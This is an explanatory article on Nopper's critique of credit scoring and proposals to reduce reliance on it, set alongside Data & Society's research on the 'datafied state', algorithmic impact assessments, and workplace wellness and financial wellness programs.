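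In her 2023 Convergence interview, she explained how the two ideas fit together. She said a public registry was probably one of the better short-term options if it helped start a larger political argument, but it should not be "the horizon." Publishing a formula shows people how lenders judge them, but the judgment matters just as much. Even with a fair registry, people would still have to go through financial institutions to get what they need. She wanted housing, health care and education to become public goods so that fewer people would have to borrow for them.

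Abolition could mean that a government bans scores and leaves the rest of the economy alone, or that it reduces the need to borrow until scores matter much less. Nopper is mainly interested in the second, but critics usually object to the first, arguing that lenders without scores would still want to know who was likely to repay and might fall back on something worse.

Before credit scoring spread, loan officers relied heavily on personal impressions, and credit investigators collected gossip. Maurice Weeks, who hosted the Convergence interview, described how the Retail Credit Company, later renamed Equifax, marked a Princeton professor as a moral risk in the late 1960s because she lived with a man she had not married. Lenders adopted scoring partly in response to complaints about such judgments. Nopper accepts that the complaints were valid, but says that FICO used them to present its product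 as scientific and therefore free of discrimination. The old system is an imperfect guide to what would follow a ban on scoring today, because some forms of lending discrimination that were legal at the time are now illegal.

Even scrupulously fair lenders would have a problem. Suppose that a lender makes one-year loans, pays 5% for its own money and recovers nothing from borrowers who default. If a share p of its borrowers default, it breaks even at an interest rate of

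r = 1.05 / (1 − p) − 1

Safe borrowers, 2% of whom default, would pay 7.1% interest. Risky borrowers, 20% of whom default, would pay 31.3%. If the lender has equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart, the average default rate is 11% and everyone pays 18%. The risky borrowers pay much less, but the safe ones pay more than twice as much as before. If half of the safe borrowers then stop borrowing, the average default rate rises to 14% and the interest rate to 22.1%. Banning scores in this market would transfer money from safe borrowers to risky ones and reduce total lending.

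In 2012 a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting the defaults of 2.8 million people, about a fifth of all adults. In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) found that borrowing rose by about 12% among people who now looked safer to banks and fell by about 6% among those who now looked riskier. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Apparent risk rose most for poorer borrowers with short credit histories and no defaults, because banks could no longer tell them apart from people who had defaulted. Reliable people with little money are among the people Nopper most wants to protect, so this is strong evidence against deleting credit data and changing nothing else.

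Limiting the use of credit reports outside lending can also backfire. Bartik and Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, studied American states that restricted employers' credit checks and found that Black job seekers became less likely to find work. Employers seem to have relied more on other methods, such as interviews, from which they learned less about Black applicants. Demos and Cuttino both want to keep credit information from employers. There may still be good reasons to do so, but it would not necessarily help Black workers get jobs.

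Even accurate credit scores are open to criticism, because higher interest rates can themselves lead to missed payments. Suppose two people each have $700 a month for a car payment and savings, and buy the same $28,000 car at the average rates given earlier. The buyer with a prime score pays $525 a month and saves $2,100 in a year, while the subprime buyer pays $677 and saves $276. If each then loses $1,000 in wages, the prime buyer can cover the loss, but the subprime buyer falls behind. The lender was right to consider the subprime buyer riskier, but the higher interest rate added to that risk, and the missed payment will make the buyer's next loan more expensive too. Nobody has established how often this happens, and it may explain little of the racial gap in repayment.

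Cuttino proposes a more limited change than abolition. People without scores would get their first loan on terms similar to those for borrowers with very good scores, and their later credit would depend on whether they repaid it. Several other developed countries do not treat a missing credit history as a bad one, which Cuttino takes as evidence that the American approach is a policy choice. The proposal would not help people who already have a bad credit history.

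Nopper's larger proposal would help those people by removing some of the debts that damage their records. Free college and universal health care could prevent some missed payments on student loans and medical bills without hiding information from lenders. The proposal would also avoid the problem in Chile, since reliable borrowers could still prove they were reliable. But Nopper does not estimate what these programs would cost or how much borrowing would remain. A typical starter home costs more than three years of the median household's income, according to Cuttino. Unless the government provided housing on an enormous scale, most buyers would still need a mortgage, and lenders would still have to decide whom to lend to.

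## How the work fitted Data &amp; Society's research on algorithms and accountability

Private companies run American credit scoring, but federal law and regulators help decide which scores Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept, and the registry that Nopper endorsed would have the government hold credit files. During her fellowship, Data & Society began a research program on such overlaps between business and government called the Datafied State, its term for government that relies increasingly on data systems and automation.

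### The Datafied State and the panel on surveillance

Jenna Burrell, then the institute's director of research, and Ranjit Singh, a researcher there, introduced the program in April 2022. In *Conversations on The Datafied State*, Burrell and Singh (2022) wrote that governments were blurring the line between public and private as they bought digital systems and required people to use them. The program would examine how governments use these systems to distribute benefits and risks.

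In the introduction to *Keywords of the Datafied State*, a collection of essays that later came out of the program, Burrell, Singh and colleagues note that states have always counted people. They offer two ways to understand what newer data systems change. The systems may increase the state's power over people, or they may make bureaucracy more impersonal, with a computer applying rules that a clerk once did. Impersonal rules can be fairer, but a computer can also hide the human judgments behind them and apply them so rigidly that the results are cruel. Credit scoring has a similar history, since regulators welcomed it as a safeguard against prejudiced loan officers.

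Burrell and Singh also allow that state power may be desirable when a government uses it against powerful companies on behalf of people with little power. A public credit registry would be an attempt to do that.

The institute presented the program in three public conversations. The first was about what it would mean for government technology to serve the public interest, and the second was about automation. Nopper and Arnett helped curate the third, "Race, Surveillance, Resistance," and spoke at it on May 25, 2022. Arnett (2020) had already used that title for a law article about the burden of police surveillance on Black communities. According to Data & Society's announcement of the series, the other speakers were Raúl Carrillo, deputy director of the Law and Political Economy Project, and Alyx Goodwin, an organizer at the Action Center on Race and the Economy.

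The panel connected policing and punishment with credit scoring and the monitoring of cash. Data & Society's summary relates all of these to social control. It describes a state that gains power by watching more people and automating detection and enforcement, and so keeps racial and class hierarchies in place. The panel also discussed resistance, including efforts to regulate data collection, organize against harmful projects and propose more ethical ways of handling data.

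Cash helps to explain the connection. Someone who pays for everything in cash leaves few records for the police to search but also builds no credit history, and so has to accept compulsory visibility to get a loan.

The comparison has limits, because police surveillance and credit scoring often hurt people in opposite ways. Police watch some neighborhoods too closely, while lenders turn away people without scores because they know too little about them. With the visibility penalty, Nopper suggests that giving lenders more information about these people can expose them to too much scrutiny.

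### Arnett's comparison with cotton

Arnett (2022) published the essay *Data: The New Cotton* on the day of the panel. It compares data to cotton rather than making the common comparison to oil, because cotton draws attention to the enslaved people whose stolen labor made it valuable. The essay tells the story of Henrietta Wood, a free Black woman in Cincinnati whom a deputy sheriff kidnapped and sold back into slavery in the 1850s. She sued him for $20,000 in 1870 and eventually won $2,500.

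Arnett describes several ways companies profit from racial inequality today. Voice recognition companies used prisoners' phone calls to develop and test voice prints. A landlord wanted to install facial recognition at a mostly Black apartment complex in Brooklyn, but the tenants stopped the plan. Companies have sold ankle monitors and aerial surveillance as protection for "high-crime urban areas," a phrase Arnett reads as code for Black neighborhoods.

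Like Nopper, Arnett is more interested in who profits than in whether individuals are prejudiced. But the comparison with cotton fits prisons better than credit. A prisoner can't easily avoid the phone system and gets nothing for the voice print, whereas a tenant may want the landlord to report the rent and may get a cheaper loan as a result. Black adults are also more likely than white adults to have too little credit data for a score, which is hard to explain if credit bureaus make their money mainly by extracting data from Black people. Arnett gives examples rather than measurements, so the essay can't show how much of the data industry's profit depends on race.

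### Studying powerful people through documents

Nopper and Burrell also organized a series of workshops on how to study the datafied state. According to Data & Society's *A Guide to Investigating the Datafied State Through Documents*, Nopper had observed that inequality researchers mostly study people without power. The workshops taught researchers to examine people with power instead, using patents, lobbying reports, legislative records, requests for proposals and city contracts.

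A patent doesn't prove that a company has built anything, because large technology companies patent many ideas they never intend to use. A company's investor filings are a better guide to what it considers its main business. The Freedom of Information Act covers only federal agencies, so researchers investigating a city's police software have to request records under state or local rules.

The guide also describes the work of Angèle Christin, a Stanford professor who observed how courts in a southern state used risk scores, which judges can consider when setting bail. The scores were near the bottom of a huge pile of papers, and people in court often did not mention them. A researcher who had studied only the formula could easily have overestimated the scores' influence.

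Nopper's work on credit scoring relies on the same kind of evidence. She used testimony, legislative bills and company statements to show who wanted more data in credit files and what they stood to gain. Those documents are good evidence that VantageScore's owners had a commercial interest in promoting inclusion. She could not learn from them how many tenants would lose an apartment because of a late electricity bill, which would require payment records, surveys or a trial.

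The fellows looked back on their year in a conversation with Amrute that Data & Society published. They included Murali Shanmugavelan, whom the institute also lists as a 2021–22 fellow, and Tiara Roxanne, a postdoctoral researcher. Amrute asked what happens when people with expertise in race, caste and indigeneity come together. The group talked about research methods, curricula and panels, and about swapping recipes during the second year of the pandemic. Nopper's suggested readings included an interview with the civil rights leader Julian Bond about the need to organize. In June 2022, the institute announced "Race, Tech, and the State" as the theme of its next fellowship year (Data & Society, 2022).

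### How an algorithmic impact assessment works

Some other researchers at the institute were asking how to hold the makers and users of algorithms accountable. In June 2021, two months before Nopper's fellowship began, they published *Assembling Accountability*, a report on algorithmic impact assessments (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021). An impact assessment is a structured attempt to work out what a system may do to people and who should fix any problems. The idea comes from older assessments of effects on the environment, human rights and privacy.

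People use the term for many things. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* mentions human rights assessments that Facebook and Google commissioned of their own products, and the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2019 bill that would have required companies with many users to assess systems that affect sensitive parts of people's lives.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues wrote *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) for the AI Now Institute, a research group separate from Data & Society. The paper sets out a procedure for government agencies.

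1. The agency reviews a system before acquiring it.
2. It tells the public about the system and discloses what it has learned.
3. The public can comment.
4. People can challenge the agency if they think its process has been unfair.
5. The agency renews the assessment later.

Suppose a city housing agency has 100 apartments and 1,000 families who want one. It is considering buying software that scores applicants partly on their utility payments. In its review, the agency finds that the software wrongly marks 20% of reliable Black families as risky, compared with 10% of reliable white families. It publishes the results. Tenants' groups reply that many of the wrongly marked families paid late only because the utility company let them. The agency has the developer change the software to ignore such bills, and both error rates fall to 8%. Nobody challenges the process, and the agency tests the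 software again a year later.

Moss and colleagues would call the difference in error rates an impact, meaning something an assessor can measure. The harm is what happens to people, in this case a reliable family that doesn't get a home. They want assessors to identify the harms before deciding what to measure, because an assessor who starts with whatever is easy to measure may miss the harm.

They find ten components that all impact assessments share, including who carries out the assessment, whom they consult, what the public can see and what remedy people can get. An assessment can fail on any of these. Companies have strong financial reasons to keep the process internal, and agencies may treat a compulsory assessment as a form to fill in. A companion paper, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), presents assessments as an emerging form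 of accountability for organizations that build or use automated systems. What an assessment measures depends partly on who has to answer to whom.

The institute has continued this work. Singh became a senior researcher at its Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab, which develops ways to evaluate the effects of algorithms. Data & Society's list of public talks, *Databites*, includes one on red-teaming, where testers try to make a system produce harmful results, for generative AI.

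### Fixing a system or getting rid of it

In the housing example, 900 families still have no apartment after the agency has done everything right. A better score changes which families get the 100 apartments, but it doesn't add any more. Nopper's larger question is about that shortage. Rhode Island College quotes her asking why the economy is built on going into debt for basic needs. An assessor who looks only at the software could declare it a success without asking why so many families need the agency's help.

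Moss and colleagues partly anticipate this criticism. They observe that an algorithm can do harm when it works as intended, as well as when it makes mistakes. Errors in facial recognition have led to wrongful arrests, but a perfectly accurate system could still frighten people away from a protest. Nopper's example of the late utility bill also shows harm from a system that is working as intended.

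They also think assessments should address who decides what a system may do. A strong assessment could therefore end with the housing agency refusing to buy the software. Nopper supported closer oversight of scoring formulas while hoping for an economy that wouldn't need the formulas. The two approaches conflict most when assessors can recommend improvements but can't reject a system.

People who want to abolish a system can fail to ask what will replace it. Without the software, the agency still has to choose 100 families out of 1,000. A lottery might be fairer than a score, but a caseworker's impressions might be worse. When states restricted employers' credit checks, the methods employers used instead seem to have been worse for Black job seekers. Someone who asked beforehand how employers would choose might have foreseen this. Supporters of abolishing credit scores could assess the impacts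 of doing so, too. In the meantime, assessments could help people who will apply for a loan or an apartment long before Nopper's larger program becomes law.

### Workers' health and finances

After the fellowship, Nopper returned to the subject of data collection in two reports she wrote as a senior researcher on Data & Society's Labor Futures team. The institute had earlier invited her to discuss credit and benefits for low-wage workers.

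*Wellness Capitalism*, which Nopper wrote with the research analyst Eve Zelickson, came out in June 2023. It is about the fitness, mental health and fertility programs that employers offer as benefits. In Data & Society's interview *What's at Stake in Wellness Capitalism*, the two say that governments and employers promote these programs as a "win-win" that makes workers healthier and health care cheaper. The programs also collect a great deal of information. A large company might offer more than ten health benefits, and each supplier has its own privacy policy and data-sharing rules. Nopper and Zelickson call the result a "benefits maze" because workers often don't know where their information goes. One fitness program, MoveSpring, lets administrators see each worker's daily steps and identify the least active.

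As with rent reporting, workers can agree to take part in a wellness program without having much choice. Nopper acknowledges that workers sign up for benefits and unions fight for them, so it is hard to say that employers force them on anyone. But some workers face financial penalties if they don't take part, and those who do may not learn beforehand how companies will use their data.

Many wellness start-ups advertise AI chatbots and prediction algorithms, but Zelickson says it is unclear how much they use them. Nopper's earlier examples of social media credit scoring needed the same caution.

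Nopper's alternative to wellness programs resembles her proposal for credit. She cites the scholar W.E.B. Du Bois, who argued in the mid-1900s that the state should plan for pandemics, pay for medical research and employ health workers. In her view, wellness programs give employers more control over health care while leaving working conditions largely unchanged. But she doesn't want employers to stop collecting data altogether, because protecting workers in a pandemic requires some of it. That fits her support for a public credit registry, which would also need a lot of personal data.

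Nopper's 2024 report, *Medicalizing Inequity*, brought together her work on money and on employers. It examines "financial wellness" programs, which treat a worker's finances as a kind of health that better habits can improve. Employers offer money management tools, financial services and new ways to get paid. Nopper warns that workers may end up in debt to their bosses, and that employers may learn about workers' private finances and use the information against them.

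For this report, Nopper interviewed 50 people who work in financial reform, labor organizing, law and public health. They are well placed to notice the risks of financial wellness programs, but their interviews can't show how often employers misuse the data or how many workers the programs help.
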